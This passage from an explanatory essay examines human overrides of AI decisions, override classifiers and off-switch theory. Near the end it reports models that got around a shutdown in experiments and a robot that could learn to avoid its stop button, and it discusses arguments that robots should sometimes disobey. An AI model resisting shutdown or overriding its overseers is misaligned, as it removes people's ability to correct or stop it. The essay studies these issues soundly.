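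These figures suggest that the physicians trusted the wrong party at both the start and the end of the experiment. At the start they did worse than the AI would have alone, so their overrides must have done more harm than good. At the end the AI was always wrong, so every right answer required an override. The physicians often did override it, but they still got about 42% of the cases wrong. Not all of those errors came from over-trust, because a physician who has trouble recognising a heart murmur will make some mistakes even without an AI.

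Requiring one group to form its own view before seeing the AI's answer, a technique called *cognitive forcing*, didn't help. In the final block, where the AI was always wrong, this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. People's tendency to stick to their first answer doesn't easily explain this result, because ignoring the AI was a good policy in that block. With so few physicians, part of the gap may be chance.

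The result also seems to conflict with the experiments by Noti and Chen and by Ma and colleagues, in which people did well when they answered first. But in the most successful versions, software also chose when to show the AI's answer, and the benefit may have come mostly from that choice rather than from answering first.

Neely notes that the experiment tested a single diagnostic skill, that 38% of the participants were still in training, and that the AI failed far more abruptly than most systems do. But an abrupt failure ought to be easier to notice than a gradual one, so the last limitation is not very reassuring.

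### Teachers and an obviously wrong mark

The physicians may have missed errors because heart sounds are hard to judge. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, removed that difficulty. They showed 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with five answers, each already labeled correct or incorrect, and a mark of 5 out of 10. The teachers then gave their own mark.

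The 5 was always wrong by three points. For half of the teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair mark was 8 and the 5 was too harsh. For the others, only one answer was correct, so the fair mark was 2 and the 5 was too generous. The researchers also varied at random whether the 5 supposedly came from a colleague or from an AI. They measured how far each teacher's mark was from the fair one:

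| Mark under review | From a colleague | From an AI | Difference after adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too harsh | 1.384 points | 1.584 points | +0.300 (p = 0.003) |
| Too generous | 1.930 points | 1.813 points | −0.108 (p = 0.685) |

When the mark was too harsh, teachers ended up about 22% further from the fair mark if they thought an AI had given it, after adjusting for differences between teachers such as age and experience. When the mark was too generous, the AI label made no detectable difference, but this estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect as large as the one for harsh marks. A test that combined both groups found that the label mattered more for harsh marks.

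Most of the error came from deference to an existing mark, whoever had given it, and the AI label added a comparatively small amount. A teacher who left the mark of 5 unchanged would have been three points off. Teachers who thought it came from a colleague were still 1.4 points off on average, even though they only had to count the correct answers and multiply by two.

These teachers were somewhat unwilling to let AI grade, averaging −1.03 on a scale from −5 to +5. Asking staff whether they trust a system is evidently a poor way to find out whether they defer to it. The label's effect on harsh marks was statistically significant among teachers under 51, those with a postgraduate degree, those who taught humanities and those who felt confident with technology. It was close to zero in the opposite groups. Goulas and colleagues warn that some of these differences may be due to chance, so a school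 shouldn't assume that its older teachers are unaffected by the label.

The paper's explanation is that teachers took harshness as a sign of competence. The evidence comes from questions that teachers answered after giving their marks, so some may have rated the grader highly to justify what they had just done. The paper also attributes most of the effect to a belief that the AI was more competent than a colleague, which is inconsistent with its finding that teachers rated the AI's ability lower than a colleague's, for harsh marks as well as generous ones.

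The news site Silicon Canals reports that the averages in the paper's text differ slightly from those in its results table, though both sets give the 22% figure. It also reports that the teachers were older and better educated than Greek teachers in general, and that a typical participant finished the survey in 7.2 minutes. Teachers might be more careful when deciding a real student's mark, or less careful when they have forty exercises to mark in an evening.

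### Recruiters with better and worse AI

People have less reason to check an AI's work as the AI improves. Dell’Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* describes a model in which this makes final decisions worse. In a simplified version, a right decision is worth 1 to a recruiter, and a careful check always reveals the right answer but takes 0.2 worth of effort. If the AI is right 75% of the time, she nets 0.80 by checking and 0.75 by following the AI, so she checks and is always right. If the AI is right 85% of the time, she nets 0.85 by following it, so she stops checking and is right only 85% of the time.

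The recruiter in this example isn't careless, since checking isn't worth the effort to her. The employer may disagree, because a bad hire usually costs the firm more than it costs her. The example also depends heavily on the assumption that a check always reveals the truth. If checks sometimes failed, the better AI could easily lead to better decisions.

To test the idea, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters, each of whom judged whether 44 job applicants were good enough at mathematics to deserve an interview. The applications described real people who had taken an OECD mathematics test, so Dell'Acqua knew the right answers. Recruiters worked either without an AI or with one that was right always, about 85% of the time, or about 75% of the time. They knew how accurate their AI was, had eight practice rounds with it, and could earn a bonus of up to $20 for accuracy.

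On average, recruiters made better decisions with an AI of any quality than without one. But those with the 75% AI spent more time on each application than those with the 85% AI, followed its advice less often, and scored higher. The difference in scores was statistically significant only on a ten-point scale that also counted how confident the recruiters were, not on a count of right and wrong decisions. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that people make less effort with a better AI than that they make worse decisions.

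Most of the 75% AI's advantage came from experienced recruiters, because they were more likely to think for themselves. With the perfect AI, that independence made them do worse than less experienced colleagues, because they sometimes rejected advice that was always right.

People often rely too much on their own judgment outside this experiment too. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that AI predictions didn't improve professional radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. Extra information about the patient's situation did improve it. The bail judges studied by Angelova and colleagues also lost more than they gained by overriding the algorithm.

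### Screeners who noticed a fault

The best evidence against a general tendency to over-trust AI comes from De-Arteaga and colleagues' study of a child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The county's system searched administrative records, such as those of past contact with child services, and showed screeners a risk score from 1 to 20. For some time, a fault made the system read certain facts as zero, so screeners sometimes saw the wrong score. The researchers later recalculated what each score should have been.

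When the predicted risk of a child's removal from home was high enough, the system marked the call as a mandatory investigation, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to drop it. Screeners sent 66% of all marked calls for investigation, and 57% of those marked only because of the fault. They were better at catching scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. Social workers then opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose scores should have been higher, but for only 15% of the other investigated families.

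The drop from 66% to 57% is modest, and screeners still sent most of the wrongly marked calls for investigation. But many of those decisions may have been right, because a call can deserve investigation for reasons outside the score. Most of the wrong scores were also close to the right ones, so screeners often had little to notice.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest several reasons for the screeners' success. The screeners could hear the caller and look up the same records themselves, so they still had the facts despite the fault. They had also learned to make these decisions before the county introduced the score, and it is unclear whether people who started the job later would do as well. The researchers couldn't test these explanations because they were studying past decisions.

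Duke Health's *Comment*, which summarises a commentary on medical AI, lists four conditions for human review to protect patients: reviewers need knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and the practical ability to intervene. The screeners met most of these conditions. The Greek teachers also had the relevant facts and could change the mark freely, yet many deferred to it. So the conditions may be necessary but are not sufficient. A screener who talks to a worried neighbour also has more reason to think about the case than a teacher who fills in a survey, and no study has separated these influences.

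The hotline's fault accidentally tested its staff, and other organisations can run the same test on purpose. Neely recommends inserting known errors into the work that people review and counting how many they catch. Organisations should also count how many sound recommendations the same people reject, because someone who rejects 80% of everything would still catch about 40 of 50 planted errors. A supermarket chain can remove a planted error before ordering any stock, while a hospital should use old cases so that no patient is at risk.

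### What a classifier changes

An override classifier can reduce excessive trust in operators' decisions by flagging the kinds of overrides that usually fail. But people react to being scored, and a test on past overrides can't show how they will react. The reactions described here are predictions based on reasoning and the studies above. No experiment appears to have measured them for an override classifier.

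Operators may stop making the kinds of overrides that the classifier scores badly. Suppose planners make 60 increases a month, of which 20 improve the forecast, and the classifier gives nearly all 60 low scores. If the planners stop making increases, the chain avoids 40 bad changes but also loses 20 good ones. The planner who knew about the festival might decide not to argue with her supervisor over 25 bottles of lemonade. When the store sells out, the chain can see that the AI's forecast was too low, but it has no record that a planner had reason to raise it.

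Operators may also learn which reasons lead to good scores. Suppose that 70 of 100 overrides with the reason "local event" were correct, compared with 30 of 100 with the reason "other". If operators notice this and choose "local event" every time, only 100 of the same 200 overrides will be correct. The classifier will keep predicting a 70% success rate for "local event" until someone retrains it. Asking for checkable details, such as the name and date of the event, would make this harder.

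The most harmful reaction may be that operators check less because they expect the classifier to catch mistakes. The classifier scores only overrides, so it can't catch a bad recommendation that an operator accepts.

Suppose an AI gets 900 of 1,000 yes/no cases right. An operator corrects 60 of its mistakes and wrongly reverses 20 of its right answers, which brings the total to 940. The hospital then introduces a classifier that cancels 15 of the 20 wrong overrides and 10% of the correct ones:

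| | Correct overrides that take effect | Wrong overrides that take effect | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No classifier | 60 | 20 | 940 |
| Classifier, operator as careful as before | 54 | 5 | 949 |
| Classifier, operator corrects only 40 mistakes | 36 | 5 | 931 |

A test on past records would predict the 949, but if the operator relaxes, the hospital gets 931. That is worse than having no classifier, even though the classifier is as accurate as the test suggested. To notice this, the hospital has to track the mistakes operators accept as well as their overrides.

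Supervisors can become less careful in the same way. A supervisor who used to phone the store about a surprising change may start approving everything that scores above the cut-off. The typing error at the start of this section would then get through, because the only person who could have recognised it is no longer checking.

### A score that goes out of date

Even if people read the scores sensibly, changes in their behaviour can make the scores wrong. Suppose a chain trained its classifier when 30% of overrides were correct, and the classifier now gives an override a score of 0.50. If planners have since become more careful and 60% of overrides are now correct, the right score for the same evidence may be 0.78.

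The calculation is easiest with *odds*, which are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is not. A probability of 0.50 means odds of 1. To update the score, multiply its odds by the change in the odds for overrides in general:

new odds = old odds × (0.60 / 0.40) / (0.30 / 0.70) = 1 × 1.5 / 0.43 = 3.5

Odds of 3.5 correspond to a probability of 3.5 / 4.5, or 0.78.

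Counting overrides shows why. Suppose the training records held 1,000 overrides, 300 correct and 700 wrong. Of these, 120 had the same recorded features as the new override, and half of those 120 were correct, so the new override scores 0.50. Planners then start calling stores before they change a forecast, which prevents five out of every seven wrong overrides, whatever their features. That leaves 300 correct and 200 wrong overrides, so 60% are correct. The group of 120 shrinks to about 77, with all 60 correct overrides but only about 17 wrong ones, so 78% of that group are correct.

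The difference can reverse a decision. With the earlier stakes, where a correct override earned $300 and a wrong one lost $700, the cut-off was 0.70, so the chain would reject an override that scored 0.50. If that override's true chance of being correct is 0.78, accepting it would earn about $78 on average. People who trust the classifier here trust the operators too little, because the score still reflects how careless the operators used to be.

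The correction isn't always right, however. Suppose the planners had instead reached 60% by giving up only the overrides that the classifier scored lowest. The group in the example would still have 60 correct and 60 wrong overrides, and its score of 0.50 would still be accurate. Applying the formula would make the chain accept these overrides and lose an average of $200 on each. The overall success rate is the same in both cases, so to tell them apart the chain has to count how many recent overrides with scores near 0.50 were correct. This takes a steady supply of new labels, which the chain can lose if it acts on the scores in a way that hides outcomes.

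The share of correct overrides can also fall. If the developers improve the base model, it makes fewer mistakes for operators to correct. Suppose the share drops from 30% to 10% and the evidence favours correct overrides as strongly as before. A score of 0.50 should then be 0.21, and anyone who relies on the old score will accept far too many overrides. A chain should therefore check the classifier's calibration whenever it updates the base model, changes how planners work or starts showing them the scores.

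### Scoring individual operators

A classifier that uses each operator's track record will also produce what looks like a performance rating, which managers may be tempted to use to decide bonuses or dismissals. There seems to be no direct research on scoring operators this way, but simple arithmetic shows how it can go wrong.

Small samples are one problem. If a planner gets 12 of 20 overrides right, her long-run success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. Suppose a chain has 50 planners who each have a true success rate of 60% and make 20 overrides. By luck alone, two or three of them will probably get at least 16 right, and another two or three will get no more than 8 right. A manager who sees only the ranking could reward the first group and retrain the second, although the two groups are equally skilled. Pulling short records towards the average, as described earlier for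 training the classifier, reduces this problem but doesn't tell the manager who is better.

Operators also face different caseloads. In the invented example below, one planner mostly handles new products, which are hard to forecast, and the other mostly handles established ones.

| | Established products | New products | All overrides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner 7 | 9 of 10 correct (90%) | 36 of 90 correct (40%) | 45% |
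| Planner 8 | 72 of 90 correct (80%) | 3 of 10 correct (30%) | 75% |

Planner 7 does better with both kinds of product but looks much worse overall. It is fairer to compare each planner with what an average planner would have achieved on the same mix of products. Together, the two planners were right in 81% of their overrides for established products and 39% for new ones. At those rates, planner 7 would have had 43.2 correct overrides and planner 8 76.8. Planner 7 had 1.8 more than that and planner 8 had 1.8 fewer, differences small enough to be luck.

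This adjustment works only for differences that the chain has recorded. If managers give their best planner the stores with the most unpredictable customers, and nothing in the data marks those stores as difficult, she will still look worse than she is. Angelova and colleagues could compare bail judges fairly because defendants were assigned to them largely at random, but few workplaces assign cases that way.

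Rating operators by their success rate also rewards timidity. A planner who makes five safe overrides, all correct, scores 100%, while a colleague who gets 35 of 50 right scores only 70%. But if each correct override earns the chain $300 and each wrong one loses it $300, the colleague has earned $6,000 and the planner $1,500. An organisation that insists on rating operators should measure the total gain from their overrides, adjusted for caseload, instead of the share that were correct.

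Some features that help predict whether an override is correct are unfair to use when judging a person. If new staff have a lower success rate on average, a classifier will give a new planner low scores before she has made any mistakes. Those scores may be acceptable for deciding whether someone should recheck her forecast, but it would be wrong to include them in her appraisal. She should also be able to see her record and dispute its labels, especially where a reviewer decided whether she was right.

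An operator's record, even if long and fair, may not apply to a different AI, as the results of Dell'Acqua's experienced recruiters suggest. An operator who scored well by correcting a poor model may start to make things worse after an upgrade, even if she works the same way. When the base model changes substantially, the organisation should give her old record less weight and start a new one.

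## Whether a classifier should be able to block an override

In several examples so far, the organisation rejects every override that scores below the cut-off. This gives a statistical model the final decision, even though the person may have information that the model lacks. The organisation can also use the score without automatically rejecting the override.

### Four powers

Suppose the lemonade planner raises the forecast from 100 to 130 bottles and the change gets a low score. The supermarket chain could give its classifier any of four powers:

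| Power | What happens to the 130 | Who has the last word |
|---|---|---|
| Advise | The planner sees the score and can ignore it | The planner |
| Require a reason | The order goes out at 130 once she has explained the change | The planner |
| Refer | A supervisor or colleague accepts or rejects the change | The second person |
| Refuse | The store gets 100 | Whoever set the cut-off, weeks or months earlier |

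Refusing the change is the only option that always keeps the planner's private information about the festival from affecting the order. That information can still affect the order if the chain asks for a reason or refers the change to someone else. But a referral has the same effect as a refusal if nobody answers before the delivery lorry leaves, so the chain also has to decide what to do with changes that nobody has reviewed by then.

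Some public agencies already require a written justification and a supervisor's approval for every override. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) lists these rules among the measures that researchers still need to evaluate. Agencies could reduce the burden by applying the rules only to overrides that a classifier scores as unlikely to be correct.

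In *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines*, Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue that a machine that refuses a command should always give reasons, and that in many cases the user should be able to insist by showing authority and accepting liability. Under their proposal, the user could insist on a command that endangers only the user or breaks a rule, but not on one that endangers other people. If the machine refuses for the sake of efficiency, the user could insist only in an emergency. This is a position paper, and they have not tested the scheme on users.

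The paper's clearest case for refusal is a robot guide dog whose blind owner tells it to cross while a driver is running a red light. The approaching car is a specific, observable reason to disobey. A 20% score from an override classifier is a much weaker reason, because it only reflects how similar overrides turned out. An organisation can act on specific reasons without a classifier. For example, a pharmacy system can use a simple rule to block a dose 100 times the maximum.

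### Corrections and stop commands

The overrides discussed so far each correct one decision. A *stop command* halts the whole system or a task it is carrying out. For example, an operator might stop an AI agent that has begun deleting the wrong files.

It is much harder to estimate whether a stop command is correct than whether a correction is. The label for a correction compares two actions in one case, but the value of a stop depends on everything the system would have done until someone restarted it. Operators also rarely stop systems, so there are few records to learn from.

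A stop command may also mean that the classifier's own inputs are wrong. Suppose a broken data feed reports zero sales in every store, the base model starts cancelling orders, and a planner stops the system. If the classifier uses the same feed, the cancellations will appear to match demand, so it will give the stop a low score. An organisation can therefore sensibly let a classifier block some corrections but no stops.

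### The argument for refusing corrections

The case for refusal runs as follows:

1. In some settings, most overrides make the result worse.
2. A classifier can identify overrides that will probably do so.
3. Refusing those overrides would therefore improve results.

There is good evidence that overrides do harm on average in some settings. The car-parts retailer lost profit by following its buyers' overrides, and most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm. Green cites research from several American jurisdictions which found that judges often overrode recommendations to release defendants, and were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. But a few large mistakes can make overrides harmful on average even if most of them help.

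The Zalando experiments are the best evidence that a score can identify bad overrides in advance, although the second experiment was less conclusive. Even a perfectly calibrated score can't identify which of the overrides it predicts are bad are actually correct, but the operators who made those overrides may know why they are right.

The conclusion also requires a comparison with the weaker powers. Suppose 100 overrides score 20%, and 20 of them are in fact correct. The chain asks for a checkable reason each time, and planners withdraw 60 of the 80 wrong overrides and 4 of the 20 correct ones. If a correct override earns $300 and a wrong one loses $300, the results are:

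| Policy | Correct overrides that take effect | Wrong overrides that take effect | Result compared with following the AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept all | 20 | 80 | −$18,000 |
| Require a reason | 16 | 20 | −$1,200 |
| Refuse all | 0 | 0 | $0 |

Refusing the overrides is worth $18,000 more than accepting them unconditionally, but only $1,200 more than asking planners for a reason. If planners had withdrawn 65 of the wrong overrides instead of 60, asking would have been the better policy. Of the 36 overrides that planners insisted on, 44% were correct, so the classifier's score of 20% was too low for them. An operator's decision to insist is new evidence that the score doesn't take into account.

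These figures are invented, but a chain could get real ones by refusing a random half of its low-scoring overrides and asking for a reason in the other half. It should also watch for planners who work around the system, because a planner who can't change the forecast may phone the warehouse and order 30 extra bottles, which leaves no override to learn from.

Letting a classifier block overrides is easiest to defend where decisions are frequent, mistakes do little harm, and the organisation still allows a random share of the overrides the classifier rejects. These conditions hold for discounts on boots but not for bail decisions.

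### The off-switch game

Researchers in AI safety have studied a more extreme version of this question, in which a machine can prevent a person from switching it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes a robot whose goal is to do what is best for a human but which is uncertain what that is. The robot can immediately take an action whose value to the human is U, switch itself off, or wait for the human to approve the action or switch it off. Switching off has a value of zero.

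If the human always decides correctly, she approves the action only when U is positive. Waiting is then at least as good as anything else the robot could do:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0)

The left side is the expected value of waiting. The right side is the better of acting at once and switching off.

Suppose there is an 80% chance that the action is worth 10 and a 20% chance that it does 30 worth of harm. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30 = 2 on average. Waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, because the human prevents the harm. The robot therefore gains 6 by leaving its off switch alone. If it were certain that the action was worth 10, waiting would gain nothing, so its reason to accept being switched off comes from its uncertainty about what the human wants.

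But people make mistakes. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler an off switch. In the numerical example, suppose the human makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth

0.8 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × 30 × e = 8 − 14e

Deferring to the human is better than acting at once if the human is wrong less than 43% of the time. If the robot were 99% sure that the action was good, the limit would fall to about 3%. A confident robot therefore has reason to defer only to people who are almost never wrong, even though its confidence may be mistaken. But programming the robot to be very unsure would make it less useful, because it would underrate its own knowledge.

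### When the machine's model is wrong

Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) argue in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that a robot should sometimes disobey. Their robot receives orders from a person who sometimes gives bad ones. It uses the orders to estimate what the person wants, then takes the action that best fits this estimate. They prove that if the robot's model is right and it makes the best use of the orders, it does at least as well on average as a robot that always obeys, and better when the person is imperfect.

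A coffee machine, for example, might learn that its owner wants decaf in the evening and treat an order for espresso at 11 p.m. as a slip. That would usually be right. But if she has to work all night and the machine has no information about her deadline, it would be wrong to ignore the order.

Milli and colleagues simulated this kind of failure. A robot whose model left out some features that mattered to the human obeyed less than it should have, and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. If the model instead included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than one that always obeyed. An override classifier's model is by definition missing the human's private information, so a classifier that can block overrides is most likely to fail on the ones most worth keeping.

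Milli and colleagues propose a partial safeguard. The robot obeys every order for a trial period and checks whether the orders make sense under any preferences that its model allows. If many don't, the model is probably missing something, and the robot goes on obeying. In the simulation, a trial period of ten orders improved results when the model was missing features and did no harm otherwise. A chain could do something similar by running its classifier silently for a few months before letting it block any overrides. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

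Carey (2017) replies in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that such safeguards can fail along with the rest of the software. Suppose a programming error makes the robot treat a good action and a bad one as the same. During the trial, the human always orders the good action, and the robot's predictions look perfect. After the trial, the robot always carries out the bad one. If the good action is shutting down, the robot will ignore every command to stop.

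Carey's main example shows how much harm a programming error can do. A robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, depending on what the human wants. In 10% of cases, a programmer has put a plus sign where there should be a minus, so the robot calculates that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. It then takes the risky action whatever the human orders, even a shutdown. The error and the −50 coincide in 5% of cases, which contribute −2.5 to the expected value. No case is worth more than 2, so the expected value is negative and the human would be better off without the robot.

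If the robot instead has a hard-wired rule to shut down on command, the human can order the safe action and stop the robot when it disobeys. The average result is then 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. The rule isn't a complete solution, because a faulty robot may avoid situations in which the command works. Carey therefore recommends a small, separate shutdown module that engineers can verify, and a robot with no incentive to remove or ignore it. By the same reasoning, a stop command should never pass through an override classifier.

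Experiments with language models suggest that engineers shouldn't rely on a model's cooperation either. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses a study by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues in which thirteen models solved mathematics problems and learned partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, all from 2025, got around the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. An explicit instruction to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4.

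Thorstad considers this weak evidence about real emergencies, because nothing harmful depended on the task. Another team eliminated the behaviour in three leading models by telling them how to comply. Even so, a stop button is unreliable if it works only when the instructions are clear enough.

### When each side knows something the other doesn't

Even an operator who never makes a mistake may lack information. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which an AI assistant has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows whether her computer runs the old or the new operating system, and the assistant knows which of the two the code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code has a payoff of zero.

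| | Code for the old system | Code for the new system |
|---|---|---|
| Old computer | +3 | −5 |
| New computer | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks permission, the user's best policy is to approve on a new computer and refuse on an old one, which gives an average result of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs code for the old system without asking, and asks only about code for the new system, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. A perfectly rational user is therefore better off when the assistant sometimes acts without asking her.

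Garber and colleagues also prove that if one party knows everything the other knows, that party can have sole power to decide without making the result worse. Neither the planner nor the classifier is in this position, because the planner knows about the festival and the classifier has the results of thousands of earlier overrides. *Human Control* (2023) uses a similar condition to prove that a machine that learns human values will shut down when it should. The proof requires, among other things, that the machine knows what the human has observed.

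If one party can tell the other everything it knows, the other can safely decide alone. This favours referring an override to a supervisor over letting the classifier refuse it, because a supervisor can read both the planner's reason and the score, while most classifiers can't make much use of a written reason such as a street festival. But Garber and colleagues found cases in which limited communication made it optimal for the AI to bypass the human more often.

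### A rare emergency

Stop commands have very unequal stakes. Suppose a needless stop costs a warehouse $100 in lost time, while ignoring a needed one leads to a fire that destroys $1 million of stock. Blocking a needed stop then costs 10,000 times as much as allowing a needless one. The threshold formula gives

p > 1 / (1 + 10,000) ≈ 0.0001

The warehouse should therefore block a stop only if the chance that it is needed is below about 1 in 10,000. If a classifier gives a 99% probability that a stop is unnecessary, the remaining 1% is still about 100 times too high. Blocking the stop would cost 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,000 on average, while allowing it would cost 0.99 × $100 = $99.

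It takes an enormous number of records to support a probability that low. Suppose that none of n similar stops was needed. Statisticians use the *rule of three*, which gives an upper limit of about 3/n for the true rate, with 95% confidence. The rule comes from finding the rate p at which n needless stops in a row would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For an upper limit of 0.0001, n has to be about 30,000. A company that records ten such stops a week would need nearly 58 years to collect that many. If even one of the stops turned out to be needed, the company would need about 47,000 stops.

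The old stops also have to resemble the new one. If the warehouse starts storing lithium batteries, 30,000 needless stops from earlier years are poor evidence that the next one is needless.

The stop command itself also makes an emergency more likely. Thorstad makes this point about AI systems in general: a human's request to shut down is a credible sign that something may be badly wrong. Take a quieter site with an emergency in one of every 100,000 hours. Staff press the button in 90% of emergencies and in one of every 10,000 ordinary hours. When someone presses it, the chance of an emergency is

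(0.9 × 0.00001) / (0.9 × 0.00001 + 0.0001 × 0.99999) ≈ 0.08

Once someone presses the button, the chance rises from 0.001% to about 8%, roughly 800 times the cut-off, even though most presses are false alarms.

However, switching off a ventilator or halting a car on a motorway can kill someone. Engineers can prevent both dangerous stops and stops by a toddler without a classifier that judges the command. They can design a safer way to stop, such as having the car pull over first, and keep the button out of the toddler's reach.

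### What European law requires

The EU's AI Act also distinguishes between corrections and stops. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to disregard, override or reverse the system's output. They must also be able to interrupt the system with a stop button or a similar procedure that halts it in a safe state.

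Article 14 doesn't apply yet. A 2026 amendment postponed the rules for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment and credit scoring, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a page from the Slovenian regulator AKOS. For AI in products that EU safety law already covers, such as medical devices, the amendment moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

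Article 14 won't prevent a supermarket from blocking its planners' changes to a lemonade forecast, because that isn't a high-risk use. But Article 14 would be hard to reconcile with a recruitment system that refused a recruiter's override and gave her no other way to reverse the AI's decision. Referring the override to a second person looks easier to defend, provided that person can reverse the output in time. The text doesn't mention override classifiers, so these conclusions are an interpretation of it.

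For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, Article 14 generally requires two people to confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Here the second person checks a decision to accept the AI's output, not a decision to override it.

### Green's objection to human oversight

Giving people a legal right to override an AI doesn't make them good at deciding when to do so. Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other documents on human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by machines, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that none of these approaches reliably prevents harm, because people are generally bad at judging when an algorithm is wrong. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were.

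Green also thinks these policies make bad algorithms look safe. Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to use a risk score in sentencing, and upheld one sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that a score has no purpose if it may never change a decision.

The human also takes the blame. After Detroit police arrested the wrong man because of a facial recognition match, the software companies and the police chief blamed the investigators, although the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96% of the time. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* uses Madeleine Clare Elish's term for a person in this position, the "moral crumple zone", named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash.

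Green concludes that if an algorithm needs many overrides, the agency should improve it or stop using it. Before adopting any algorithm for important decisions, an agency should justify it in writing, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and obtain public approval. An override classifier is itself an algorithm, so it should meet the same requirements. Blocking overrides could also make the problem of blame worse, since an operator might have to answer for a decision she tried to change. An agency that lets a classifier block overrides should therefore name the person responsible for its cut-off.

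Green's evidence is a strong argument against assuming that a human in the loop will catch mistakes, but it doesn't show that people never catch them. Green cites the child-abuse hotline study as evidence that they sometimes do.

### Overrides as training data

A classifier can also suppress an override after it has taken effect. Developers often want to retrain the base model on operators' corrections. If they treat every correction as right, the model will learn the operators' mistakes, as in the case of the heart-failure drug that a system stopped recommending. An obvious remedy is to weight each override by the classifier's estimate of the probability that it is correct.

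Weighting the human's answers matters only when they are the only labels available, as with an X-ray that nobody follows up. A supermarket doesn't need to do this because it can retrain its forecasts on actual sales, which are better evidence than the planner's number or the AI's.

Suppose a hospital's X-ray software reports fractures, and doctors sometimes override it with "no fracture". In the past, 20% of these overrides were correct. The hospital then buys a new scanner that leaves faint lines on its images, which the software mistakes for fractures. Doctors override the software on 50 of these images, and 45 of the overrides are correct. The classifier has no feature for the type of scanner, so it gives all 50 overrides a 20% chance of being correct.

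If the hospital discards overrides that score below 50%, it discards all 45 corrections that the software most needs. Weighting the labels by score is only slightly better, because if each image counts as 20% "no fracture" and 80% "fracture", retraining will teach the software to keep reporting fractures in such images. If the same classifier can refuse overrides, doctors can't correct the individual reports either.

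Milli and colleagues' work on missing features gives a theoretical reason to expect this failure. New faults in the base model are especially likely to cause it because the classifier learned from overrides made before those faults existed.

The hospital can protect itself by checking a random sample of low-scoring overrides against a better source, such as a follow-up scan. If only 20% of these overrides were correct, a random sample of ten would include nine or more correct ones less than once in 200,000 tries. A result like that from the new scanner's images would show that the scores were wrong. The hospital should sample from each scanner separately, because a combined sample could easily miss 50 unusual images among thousands of ordinary ones.

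Stop commands need different treatment. Suppose a warehouse robot earns a reward for each parcel it delivers, and staff often stop it in aisle 4 because people are working there. Training might teach it to avoid aisle 4, or to find a route on which nobody can reach its stop button. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) describes learning algorithms that Orseau and Armstrong modified so that they do not learn to prevent interruptions. A robot using these algorithms can still learn from its other deliveries, but the engineers have to find out why staff keep stopping it and fix the cause themselves.
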